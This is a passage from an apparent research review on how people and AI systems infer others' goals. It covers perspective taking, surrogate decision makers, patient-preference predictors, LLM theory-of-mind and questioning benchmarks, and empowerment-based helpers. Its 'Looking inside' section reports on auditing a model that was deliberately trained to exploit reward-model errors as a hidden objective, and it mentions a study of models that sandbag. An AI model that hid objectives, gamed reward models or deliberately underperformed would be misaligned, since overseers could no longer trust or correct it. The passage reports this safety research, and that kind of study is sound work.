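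| It may make one stop before its final goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, because in most clips the latest move was enough to infer the goal. It failed in the clips where the latest moves fit A and B equally well and only the earlier choice to go round the wall distinguished them. So the evidence that people do something like inverse planning comes mainly from those clips and from the third experiment.

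These correlations measure how closely people's judgments match a model's, and are weak evidence of how often people read each other correctly. The aliens had no goals of their own, because the experimenters drew their routes. The experimenters also adjusted the models to fit people's judgments, and the best value of the consistency parameter was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. A model can also match the average judgment of 16 people without matching any one of them. If half were certain of A and half were certain of B, the average would look like the judgment of one person who was undecided.

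The experimenters also made the inference easier. They told people that the circle was an agent, and in the first two experiments they marked all three places it might be going. In the third, the model considered a stop at any square of the grid, but people only had to compare two routes. When Ruth walks into the kitchen, Owen has to think of her possible goals himself.

### Imagining the other person's view

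Much of what Owen would like to know about Ruth can't be inferred from the route she takes. The usual advice is to imagine himself in her position. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (*Perspective Mistaking*, 2018) asked 336 people whether doing this makes judgements about others more accurate, and about 68% thought it would. They then tested the advice in 24 experiments, and in a 25th they compared it with asking the other person.

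The first 15 experiments used standard tests with strangers. People had to recognise emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or postures, tell fake smiles from real ones, or tell lies from the truth. One group was told to imagine being the person in the picture or video, and a control group was not. The group given this instruction did slightly worse on average, with about 60% of the control group scoring higher than its average member. But the effect was unreliable. Of 16 comparisons, three showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy and one a significant gain. These results are better evidence that the instruction didn't help than that it did harm.

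Telling people to imagine another person's view didn't help even when they knew something about that person. In the next nine experiments, people made predictions about a romantic partner or somebody they had just talked to, such as which films that person would like, which jokes they would find funny or which opinions they held. With the instruction, the average size of people's errors went up slightly, while two other measures of accuracy showed no clear difference.

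Knowing the other person did seem to help. In one of these experiments, the control group's predictions correlated on average at 0.33 with a partner's actual opinions, but only at 0.07 with a stranger's.

The instruction did make people less self-centred in a test much like the one with Sally's marble. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one. People who were trying to take Vicki's view thought it less likely that she would look in the red container, since only they and the sister knew the violin was there. A less self-centred answer is always more accurate in that test, but it may not be elsewhere. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had assumed their spouses agreed with them. If Owen and Ruth agree about most things, Owen predicts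 her preferences less accurately whenever he imagines a difference that isn't there.

The control groups were free to imagine the other person's view too, and many probably did. These experiments therefore show what happens when people try harder than usual to imagine that view, but not that Owen could do without imagining it altogether.

### Asking

In the last experiment, 104 people each predicted how their partner would respond to 20 statements, for instance that they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. They gave their predictions on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some could use whatever strategy they thought best. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partners answered in words, so the predictors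 still had to turn these answers into numbers.

| Strategy | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asking about every statement | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

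Asking reduced the average error by 40%, and imagining increased it. People who asked about only half the statements became more accurate on that half but no better on the rest. The statements were largely unrelated to one another, so in everyday life an answer to one question may reveal more about the next.

Asking was almost certain to work best, because the correct answer was whatever the partner wrote down a few minutes later. The experiment can't show whether those answers were true, and the experiments on self-report give some reason to doubt them. Surprisingly, every group thought it had got far more answers right than it had, and those who had asked about everything were hardly more confident than the rest.

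### Relatives who have to guess

If Ruth were unconscious in hospital, the doctors might ask Owen or her family which treatment she would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in various hypothetical situations and someone close to them predicted their answers. The 19,526 predictions, from 2,595 pairs, were right 68% of the time. Accuracy was no higher when the patient had chosen the surrogate, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

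That last result seems to contradict the experiment with couples, where talking was the only thing that worked. One likely reason is that the couples discussed the exact statements on the test and learned nothing useful about statements they hadn't discussed. A family conversation about not wanting to be kept alive on machines may leave open whether Ruth would accept a ventilator for a week if she had a good chance of recovery.

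Patients' wishes also depend on details they may not have considered. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people worked through five medical scenarios to train a prototype AI agent that might one day decide for them. Nine changed at least one of their stated preferences. After the fourth scenario, one of them lowered her ratings for two trade-offs, involving pain and cost, from 5 to 1 because she had come to see resuscitation as a burden. A relative who had heard her wishes before the exercise would have remembered a view she no longer held. The study was small, and the illnesses were imagined.

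Preferences also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. If 30% of a patient's answers had changed since they talked with a relative, a relative who remembered every word would be right only 70% of the time. The real limit is probably higher, because the review counted patients rather than answers, but some of the relatives' errors may come from such changes.

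The 68% figure is hard to judge without knowing how much patients differ. Suppose 70% of patients would refuse a certain treatment. Someone who always predicts refusal will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the patients, but will be wrong about everyone who wants the treatment. A test of whether Owen can read Ruth in particular would have to check whether he notices when she differs from most people.

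In the assurance game, predicting Column's choice correctly 68% of the time would raise Row's expected payoff by 0.16 if Column chose C half the time, but by almost nothing if Column chose C 70% of the time.

### Machines that guess patients' wishes

A computer could make the guess instead. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces this idea to 2007 and its first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion, so a model fitted to a large survey could estimate a patient's most likely choice from those characteristics.

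*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning, built using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its accuracy was up to 70.6% (quoted in Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, 2026), which is about as good as the relatives' 68%, or slightly better. But the two figures come from different people answering different questions, so a gap of less than three points is weak evidence of which would do better with the same patient.

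Some critics object to even accurate predictions of this kind because they rest on what similar people want, not on the patient's own values. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposed training a language model on material from or about the individual patient to meet this objection. By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished and tested a detailed prototype of this kind. They point to a study in which a language model given an interview with each person predicted that person's attitudes nearly as well as people reproduce their own answers after two weeks. This is encouraging, but medical choices may be harder to predict than general attitudes.

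Existing tests of language models on medical choices focus less on individuals. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, by Gonzalez, Engelhard and colleagues, describes earlier work in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the average patient's choices with about 70% accuracy. According to the paper, it was still unclear whether such a model could predict the choices of individuals who differ from one another, which is what matters to a family at a bedside. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

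Some comparisons make AI look better than it is by understating human accuracy. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025) put caregivers' accuracy at 50%, no better than guessing, and concluded that GPT-4 did better. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also puts relatives at the level of chance. The pooled studies contradict both papers. A model that is right 60% of the time would be more accurate than caregivers at 50%, but less accurate than the relatives in the pooled studies.

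Like the studies of relatives, all of these tests are limited because they use imagined situations and people who can still speak for themselves. Researchers do this because nobody can check a prediction about a patient who never recovers, and a patient who does recover may have been changed by the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people shortly before they lose the ability to decide, and again afterwards if they regain it.

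They also discuss a use for the model that avoids part of the problem. While Ruth is well, it could draft a statement of her wishes for her to correct. Its errors would then matter less, provided she notices them, though the experiments on choice blindness suggest that she may sometimes miss one.

### Time, mental load and reluctance

The complexity proofs measure effort by the number of steps a computer takes. For people, effort can mean at least three things: how long it takes to read someone, how much attention and memory it takes up, and how reluctant people are to do it. Owen may be able to work out what Ruth wants in a second, but only if he stops listening to the radio. Or he may have plenty of time and attention but not want to try.

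Eyal and colleagues measured how long people took. In their first 15 experiments, people told to imagine the other person's view generally took longer than the control group. In the first experiment, they spent 102 seconds on 24 faces and the control group spent 79, or about one second less per face. The extra time did not make them more accurate, as they recognised 17.9 of the emotions correctly and the control group recognised 19.1. In a later experiment, people told to think especially hard also did no better than the control group. By contrast, couples who spent five minutes asking about all 20 statements, or 15 seconds per statement, gave nearly four more exact answers.

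Taking longer on a task is only an indirect sign of mental load. Eyal and colleagues treat the extra time as a sign of effort, and people told to imagine the other person's view did report trying harder to do so and finding the task slightly more difficult. But imagining being someone else is an additional step, which could take time without straining attention or memory. When people made predictions about their partners or about strangers they had just met, the instruction made no clear difference to how difficult they found the task.

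To measure load separately, an experimenter has to occupy part of people's memory with a task such as remembering a long number, and see whether they become worse at reading others. If they do, mind-reading needs some of that memory. But other reasoning of similar complexity might need at least as much, so the experiment also needs a comparison task that involves no minds. Van de Pol and colleagues' proof raises the same issue, because the computational difficulty in it comes from reasoning about change in general.

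Eyal and colleagues conclude from earlier research that considering another person's view takes time, motivation and attention, and that people short of any of these rely more on their own view. How much this harms their accuracy depends on how similar the two people are. Suppose Owen is distracted and assumes that Ruth wants whatever he would want. He will be right 80% of the time if they agree about 80% of things, which is better than the relatives managed, but only 40% of the time if they agree about 40%. A busy helper will therefore tend to serve people less well the less they resemble him.

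Eyal and colleagues assigned people to a strategy, so they couldn't observe which one people would have avoided. To measure reluctance, an experimenter has to let people choose between considering someone's thoughts or feelings and doing something else. Even if most people choose the other task, they may do so because they expect to read the person badly or to be upset by what they find, rather than to avoid the mental work. Earp and colleagues note that relatives often find it very stressful to decide for a patient, especially if they feel solely responsible. A relative who avoids the decision may do so more because of that responsibility than because of the mental work.

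People may also not ask because they expect to gain little from it. In the experiment with couples, people who could use any strategy thought they had got 12.6 of the 20 answers exactly right, while those who had asked about every statement thought they had got 14.8. Asking therefore seemed to add about two correct answers at most, when it really added nearly four. Someone in Owen's position might skip the conversation because he dislikes the effort, or because he thinks he already knows what Ruth would say.

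## Experiments in which AI systems infer hidden goals

Like Owen, an AI system built to help Ruth can either watch what she does or ask her what she wants. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly with language models. They have also tested whether a model that correctly identifies what someone believes or intends can act on that information, which turns out to be a separate skill.

### A robot with half the plan

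In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm and a person build a structure together from nine coloured pieces. The two faced it from different sides, and each had a private picture of how it should look from there. The finished structure had to match both pictures and contain all nine pieces. Neither picture alone determined the structure, so the robot had to work out what the person's picture showed.

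The robot uses inverse planning, but it doesn't solve the person's whole planning problem for each candidate goal. Instead, a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, guesses what people would do:

1. The robot starts with four possible pictures and gives each a probability of 25%.
2. For each picture, the model lists moves that someone with that picture might plausibly make.
3. The model compares these lists with the person's actual moves and rates how well they match.
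4. The robot uses the ratings as likelihoods in Bayes' rule to update the four probabilities.
5. The model chooses an intermediate aim and then a move, taking the new probabilities into account. An ordinary program checks whether the move is physically possible. If it isn't, the model gets the reason and tries again.

Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. One version used the full method, and another used the same language model without steps 1 to 4. The third used a reinforcement learning policy trained only with another policy of the same kind. The students' average trust score before the experiment was 68.6.

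| Robot | Average steps | Students who finished | Trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that infers the person's picture | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without this inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2, including unfinished attempts | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

With five people and no significance test, a difference of 1.2 steps is only weak evidence that the inference helped. Students could also talk to the robot, so it didn't have to rely on their moves. The probability it gave to the right picture rose on average after each of its two updates, but it had only four pictures to choose from, and the right one was always among them. If the right picture had been missing, Bayes' rule would still have divided all the probability among the wrong ones.

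In simulations, two of the reinforcement learning policies finished the task together in all ten attempts, taking five steps on average. When one of them worked with a language model, the pair failed all ten times. Four of the five students also gave up in frustration on the third robot, which used one of these policies. The policies had probably learned habits that worked only with each other.

### Knowing what others believe and acting on it

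To predict how someone will pursue a goal, an agent often has to know what that person believes. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six models on stories in which people knew different things. They asked each model what the people believed and, in separate conversations, what the people should do given those beliefs.

In one task, five people have to fit five meetings into sixteen time slots. They all start out knowing each other's calendars. Then two of them learn that one of their commitments can't move after all, and either the whole group or only one go-between hears about it. The model reads the full story and has to report what each person believes about every calendar, then find the best schedule each person could propose given those beliefs.

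Claude Opus 5.5 got the beliefs right in all 455 cases but found the best schedule in only 309. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, got the beliefs right in only 66 cases but still found the best schedule in 227. This is possible because most mistakes about beliefs don't affect the schedule. In a larger set of 485 cases, a planner that ignored beliefs and used everyone's true calendar would have been right 96% of the time. Only 19 cases tested whether a model could plan from someone else's point of view. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 19 right, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each, and the two smallest models got none.

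Many of Claude's failures therefore had more to do with scheduling than with inferring mental states. On a set of 335 cases, it found the best schedule 69% of the time on its own and 84% of the time when given the correct beliefs in symbolic form.

In the other task, a model directs people who are looking for objects in a house. When Yin and colleagues told Qwen3.5-4B what each person believed, it correctly answered every question about where a person thought an object was. With the same help, it completed only 8 of 40 household tasks. Qwen3.5-9B completed only one, because in 35 of the 40 it kept exploring and never gave anyone an instruction. The three leading models completed between 37 and 40 tasks, with or without help, so in this task, failing to act on what people believed was mainly a weakness of small models. In both tasks, the goals were public and only people's knowledge of the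 facts was hidden.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tests the use of such knowledge with a game rather than with questions about it. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they must pick the same word without communicating. In one example, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches".

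| Who knows the other's profession | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't take the tailor's profession into account, so the tailor has to adapt |
| Neither player | bicycle | It relates to neither profession |

Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the other 13 models, which had 1 billion to 31 billion parameters or were lighter versions of larger models, succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time. The informed player usually failed to allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost never succeeded unless the instructions told them to think about what the other player knew. Even with this hint,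 they mostly succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without the hint. In some failed games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose different words.

The expected answer in the third situation is debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon, and the surgeon might make a similar guess from "fabric". They could then both choose "stitches", which Rocca and colleagues would count as an accidental match. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. The experiment did not compare the models with people, and each model played only with itself, which probably makes matching easier than it would be with an unfamiliar player.

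### Reasoning too far, or not far enough

Ruth and Owen meet in a narrow corridor, and both step to the same side. They remain stuck if each expects the other to move, because both stay put, or if each expects the other to stay put, because both move. They know they have the same goal, but each is wrong about how the other is thinking.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this problem with agents that reason to a fixed depth. A depth-0 agent responds to the situation without predicting its partner's reasoning. A depth-1 agent assumes its partner has depth 0, and a depth-2 agent assumes its partner has depth 1. In the simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose A or B, and each gets 5 points if their choices differ. Each sees only the other's previous choice. Suppose both have just chosen A.

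| Depth | What the agent expects its partner to do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose A again | Switches to B |
| 1 | Switch to B | Stays with A |
| 2 | Stay with A | Switches to B |

Agents one level apart therefore make different choices, and in the experiment they scored the maximum of 75 points over 15 rounds. All other pairs scored zero. Agents of equal depth fail because each is wrong about the other's depth. More reasoning isn't always better, since an agent of depth 0 gets the maximum score with a partner of depth 1 but zero with one of depth 2.

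The pattern also held in harder tasks. In a small maze where one agent had to step aside for the other, pairs one level apart finished in seven or eight moves, while almost all other pairs failed to finish within the 30-move limit. In Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen, pairs one level apart took 44 to 51 steps on average to deliver a soup, while the others averaged between 84 steps and the limit of 100.

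Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth. It models three hypothetical partners, one for each depth, and predicts what each would do next. It acts on one of these predictions and then observes what the real partner did. In one version, the agent always uses the hypothetical partner whose predictions have been wrong least often. In the other, each hypothetical partner starts with a weight of 1, and every wrong prediction multiplies its weight by about 0.37. The agent picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

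Suppose both agents choose A, and the partner then switches to B. The imaginary partners of depths 0 and 2 predicted this switch and the one of depth 1 did not, so the probabilities become 42% for depth 0, 16% for depth 1 and 42% for depth 2. The agent still can't distinguish depth 0 from depth 2, but here it doesn't have to, because both predict the same move and call for the same response.

The first version scored at least 70 of the 75 points with partners of fixed depth. But adapting to a partner can fail when the partner is adapting too. When two of these agents played each other, they scored zero because they adapted in the same way at the same time. The version that chooses at random scored 68 when it played itself, because the two agents eventually made different choices.

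A mismatch in reasoning depth matters less when there are more ways to succeed. When Mu and colleagues added a third option to the game and made the model's answers more random, mismatched pairs scored between 41 and 66 points, and one well-matched pair scored only 47. All the agents with a reasoning depth used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and were told how deeply to reason, whereas a person's depth of reasoning may vary during the day. The agents also knew their partner's goal from the start, so they were estimating part of its planner rather than its goal.

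### Assistants that have to ask

In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an assistant plans a trip for a simulated user played by the language model GPT-4o. The user at first gives only the basic details, and mostly reveals preferences when the assistant asks about the right topic. Even then, the answers are indirect. For example, a user who wants direct flights might say that they have a tight schedule. If the conversation makes no progress for a while, the user volunteers a preference.

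Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the 11 models at asking, drew out 26% of the preferences this way, and 31% in an easier version where it could recommend several options for each part of the trip. In that version, GPT-4o drew out only 13% but made the best recommendations, presumably because it could offer enough options to include a good one. A good recommendation therefore doesn't show that the assistant understood the user. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

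Models miss users' preferences partly because they seldom ask about them. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. The models they tested asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases. They then removed details from 250 complete requests. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points", with a particular focus, became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to about 11% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 4%. None of these is its developer's latest model.

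Telling a model to ask clarifying questions helps, but it also leads to needless ones. With this instruction, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions on 47% of the vaguest requests, up from 2%, but also on 43% of the complete ones. Training worked better. The researchers mapped out many possible conversations in advance, with another model suggesting questions and a simulated user answering them. They scored each question by what it revealed immediately and by the quality of the answer it eventually led to, then trained the model to prefer higher-scoring questions. After training, it asked questions on 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of the complete ones.

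Questions also take up the user's time. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scored how much of the user's attention each question took. Every question counted as one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if the assistant could have done without it. An easy question that the user had already answered would therefore count as two units. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, they found the one with the higher score more tiring in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference.

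They tested eight models on customer service tasks with simulated users. Asking raised the average score by about 3.5 points out of 100 for each unit of attention. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than 7 points per unit, and none of the others gained more than 3.3. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Limiting the number of questions had these effects across the eight models:

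| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Questions beyond the third gained only about 1.8 points per unit. Whether they are worth asking depends on how much users value their own attention, much as Row had to weigh the value of knowing Column's choice against the effort of finding out. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) instead measures the burden of a question by how sensitive the information is that the user has to disclose.

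The assistants in *Ask Less, Ask Better* also missed many requirements. In the shopping task, users left out an average of 7.1 at first, and the models uncovered only 31% of these, or about two, even with no limit on questions. This figure averages over old and new models, so the best ones may do better. To avoid needless questions, one method had the model check whether it already had the answer before asking. This made it miss slightly more requirements, because it sometimes treated options listed on a product page as things the shopper wanted. Owen would make the same mistake if he took the coffee in the cupboard as evidence that Ruth likes coffee.

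The simulated users in these benchmarks have a fixed list of preferences, know what is on it, and reveal an item when asked the right question. Real people may not know what influences them, may form a preference while answering, or may exaggerate. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), which describes another such benchmark, acknowledges that real preferences may conflict, change or depend on context, so there may be no single correct answer. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* says that its gains are probably an upper bound, since real users may give partial answers or refuse to elaborate.

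Small changes to a simulated user can reverse a result. When GPT-6 Astra could ask only one question, checking that question first raised the score by 11.7 points if users revealed only what the model asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points if they followed the original instructions for these tasks. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues don't know which kind of user is more realistic.

### Does knowing help?

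A helper could also show people what it thinks they want, so that they can correct it. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this with 279 people in a computer game. The person walks to one of four stations, and an AI partner has to work out which one and bring the matching tool there. The partner starts by giving each station a probability of 25%. Whenever the person moves away from a station, the partner multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all four to add up to 100%. If the person's first step is away from two stations, the probability of each of those two falls to about 2%. Once a station's probability exceeds 95%, the partner treats it as the goal.

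Some people could always see which stations the partner still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and the rest could not see it. The three groups needed about the same time and number of steps. They also gave similar ratings of mental load and satisfaction, with no statistically significant differences.

The paper's subtitle nevertheless states that sharing these beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration. The evidence is their written comments, which the researchers sorted into themes with ChatGPT. 36% of the people who couldn't see the partner's beliefs described being confused by its behaviour, and 49% of those who always saw them described trying to steer it. This suggests the display helped people understand their partner, but it is weak evidence that they enjoyed working with it more. The display may also have added little, because everyone could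 watch where the partner was going. Since the partner inferred people's goals in all three groups, the experiment doesn't show whether the inference itself was useful.

*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that knew more and less about their partners in the game Overcooked, using a small model, Qwen3-8B, for both players. The pair averaged 94.7 points across three kitchens. When one player received the other's actual next action and intention, the average rose by 23 points to 117.7. Telling the player to think about its partner's goals and likely actions raised the average by only 1.7 points.

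A different kind of training gained 12 points, about half the gain from perfect knowledge. While a model reasons, it represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded ten such lists from the partner's private reasoning and trained the player to predict them from what the player itself could see. After training, the player no longer needed access to its partner's reasoning. It even did better with partners it had not trained with, gaining an average of 17.3 points when it played with GPT-5.4. How much an agent gains from knowing its partner's plans will depend on the task and on how well the agent can use that knowledge. In the household task of Yin and colleagues, for example, Qwen3.5-27B completed 30 tasks when it was told people's beliefs, up from 22, while Claude Opus 5.5 went from 38 to 37.

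### Looking inside

Behaviour alone leaves an agent's goals ambiguous, but researchers can also examine an AI system's training data and internal workings. In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere described a blind test of this approach in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit known errors in the reward models that developers use to score responses. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

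The teams' methods included interpretability (studying a network's internal representations), searching the training data and trying to provoke revealing behaviour. The result therefore supports giving auditors more access, but doesn't show how much they could learn from the model's internals alone. An auditor who finds an internal variable also still has to establish what it represents, which is the difficulty in Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies a similar contest to models that deliberately underperform, so the auditors there look for a hidden ability.

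The researchers had planted the objective, so they could check whether the auditors had found it. If a model picks up its goals during ordinary training, nobody can tell the auditors whether they are right, and there may be no single objective to find.

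## Experiments in which AI helps without inferring goals

Owen may be able to help Ruth without knowing what she wants. If he clears the worktop, unlocks the larder and stays out of her way, he makes it easier for her to get tea, coffee, toast or almost anything else. Several research groups have built AI helpers on this idea. Such a helper tries to keep as many outcomes as possible within the other agent's reach, without trying to work out that agent's goal.

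### Why options help with most goals

Agents with very different final goals tend to find the same intermediate goals useful, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation. Writers on AI safety call these *convergent subgoals* and usually discuss them as a reason why a machine might seek power. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) applies the same idea to helping other agents. If almost any agent benefits from being able to reach many future states, a helper can give an agent that ability without knowing how the agent will use it.

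These experiments rely on a 2019 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can take one of two actions, and the futures open to it after the first have the same structure as some of those open after the second. For most ways rewards could be spread over the states, the second action is then more likely to be the best one. For example, one door leads to a room with one drink and another door to a room with three. If each of the four drinks is equally likely to be Ruth's favourite, the second door has a three in four chance of leading to it.

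But treating all of Ruth's goals as equally likely still assumes something about them, because it is a uniform prior. That prior makes sense when helping a stranger, but it ignores what Owen knows about his flatmate. If Ruth wants tea nine mornings out of ten and the tea is behind the first door, a helper who can open only one door should open that one.

### Measuring choice and control

Franzmeyer and colleagues call the agent that receives help the *leader*. They define three measures of how much choice it has in its current state s, where S_n is its state n steps later:

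- *discrete choice* is the number of states S_n that have a probability above zero
- *entropic choice* is the entropy of S_n, or −Σ P(S_n) log₂ P(S_n)
- *immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, or −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s)

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. It is 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes and 2 bits for four.

Suppose Ruth is on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, with a door between squares 3 and 4. At each step she stays put or moves to a neighbouring square, picking at random from those she can reach.

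| Door | Discrete choice, two steps ahead | Entropic choice, two steps ahead | Immediate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 3 | 1.48 bits | 1 bit |
| Open | 5 | 2.20 bits | 1.58 bits |

By all three measures, the helper should open the door. If Ruth were on square 2, her immediate choice would be 1.58 bits whether the door was open or closed, because the door would not affect her next step.

Entropic and immediate choice depend on what Ruth does as well as on what she could do. If she always walked straight towards the tea, both would be zero whether or not the door was open. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational leader, whose behaviour always contains some randomness. Even so, a helper could in principle raise its score by making her hesitate.

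These measures also don't distinguish variety that Ruth controls from variety that merely happens to her. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, does. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used it to train helpers. If A is a sequence of actions and S_T the state that follows it, the empowerment of a state s is

max over P(A | s) of I(A; S_T | s), where I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)

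H stands for entropy and I for *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. Suppose a lift serves four floors. If every button works, a passenger's empowerment is 2 bits. If the lift goes to a random floor whatever the passenger presses, the discrete choice is still 4 and the entropic choice still 2 bits, but the empowerment is zero. Empowerment is therefore more precise, but to calculate it the helper has to know which actions the person could take and what each would lead to. Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures need only observations of how states change.

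Empowerment assumes that the person would use her actions in the most informative way possible. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace this ideal with what she really does. Their *effective empowerment* is

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

where a_t is her action at time t and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, which is further off on average when γ is closer to 1.

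Myers and colleagues also proved that effective empowerment, E, sets a minimum on average reward: J ≥ (e/β)√E. Here J is the person's average reward over all the goals she might have, β is her consistency parameter, and e is about 2.718. Quadrupling the effective empowerment therefore doubles the guaranteed minimum. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that γ is close enough to 1, that every state can eventually be reached, and that her possible reward functions are spread uniformly over the states. The last of these is the flat prior again. The guarantee covers only the average over all those goals, so Ruth's reward for her actual goal may fall below the minimum.

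### Doors, dead ends and apples

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested their helper in small grids. They trained a leader to reach an apple, froze its policy, then trained a helper to maximise the leader's future choice. In one grid, a door stood between the leader and the apple, and it stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper learned to stand there if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future, but when it did neither, it did not learn to help and the leader never got the apple.

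In the other grid, the door was always open and the apple was in a dead end, so the leader needed no help. A far-sighted helper kept out of the way. But a helper that counted only the options a few steps ahead, while caring about the leader's later choice, stood at the entrance and blocked it. A dead end offers few moves, so the helper scored better by keeping the leader out of the place it wanted to go.

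This helper solved both problems when it looked further ahead. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method in the same grids, looking 1, 3 and 12 steps ahead, and none of these horizons worked in both grids. The method opened the door only when it looked 3 steps ahead, and left the dead end clear only when it looked 1 step ahead.

Two larger tasks used immediate choice, which takes much less computation. In the first, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper was about as useful to the leader as one trained directly to collect apples. In the second, a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because the leader's choice changes at every step, whereas its reward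 changes only when a pursuer catches it.

In both tasks, however, the researchers calculated the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy. The leader had been trained to get apples or to escape, so its policy carried information about its goal. For example, an agent waiting beside an apple for a partner has less immediate choice than one that can go to several apples. A helper in a real kitchen would first have to estimate Ruth's policy by watching her, a step these two experiments skipped.

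### Comparisons with helpers that infer goals

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The helper can move the blocks but doesn't know which square the person is heading for. One version of goal inference considered two candidate squares and another considered every square. The table shows how many times in 100 trials the person reached the goal square and, in brackets, the average number of steps in the successful trials.

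| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster and just as reliable when it started from a short, correct list. In the failures, the helper had put a block on the person's goal, and the person stood next to it and waited. This gave the helper no new evidence, so neither moved again. A real person would presumably point at the block.

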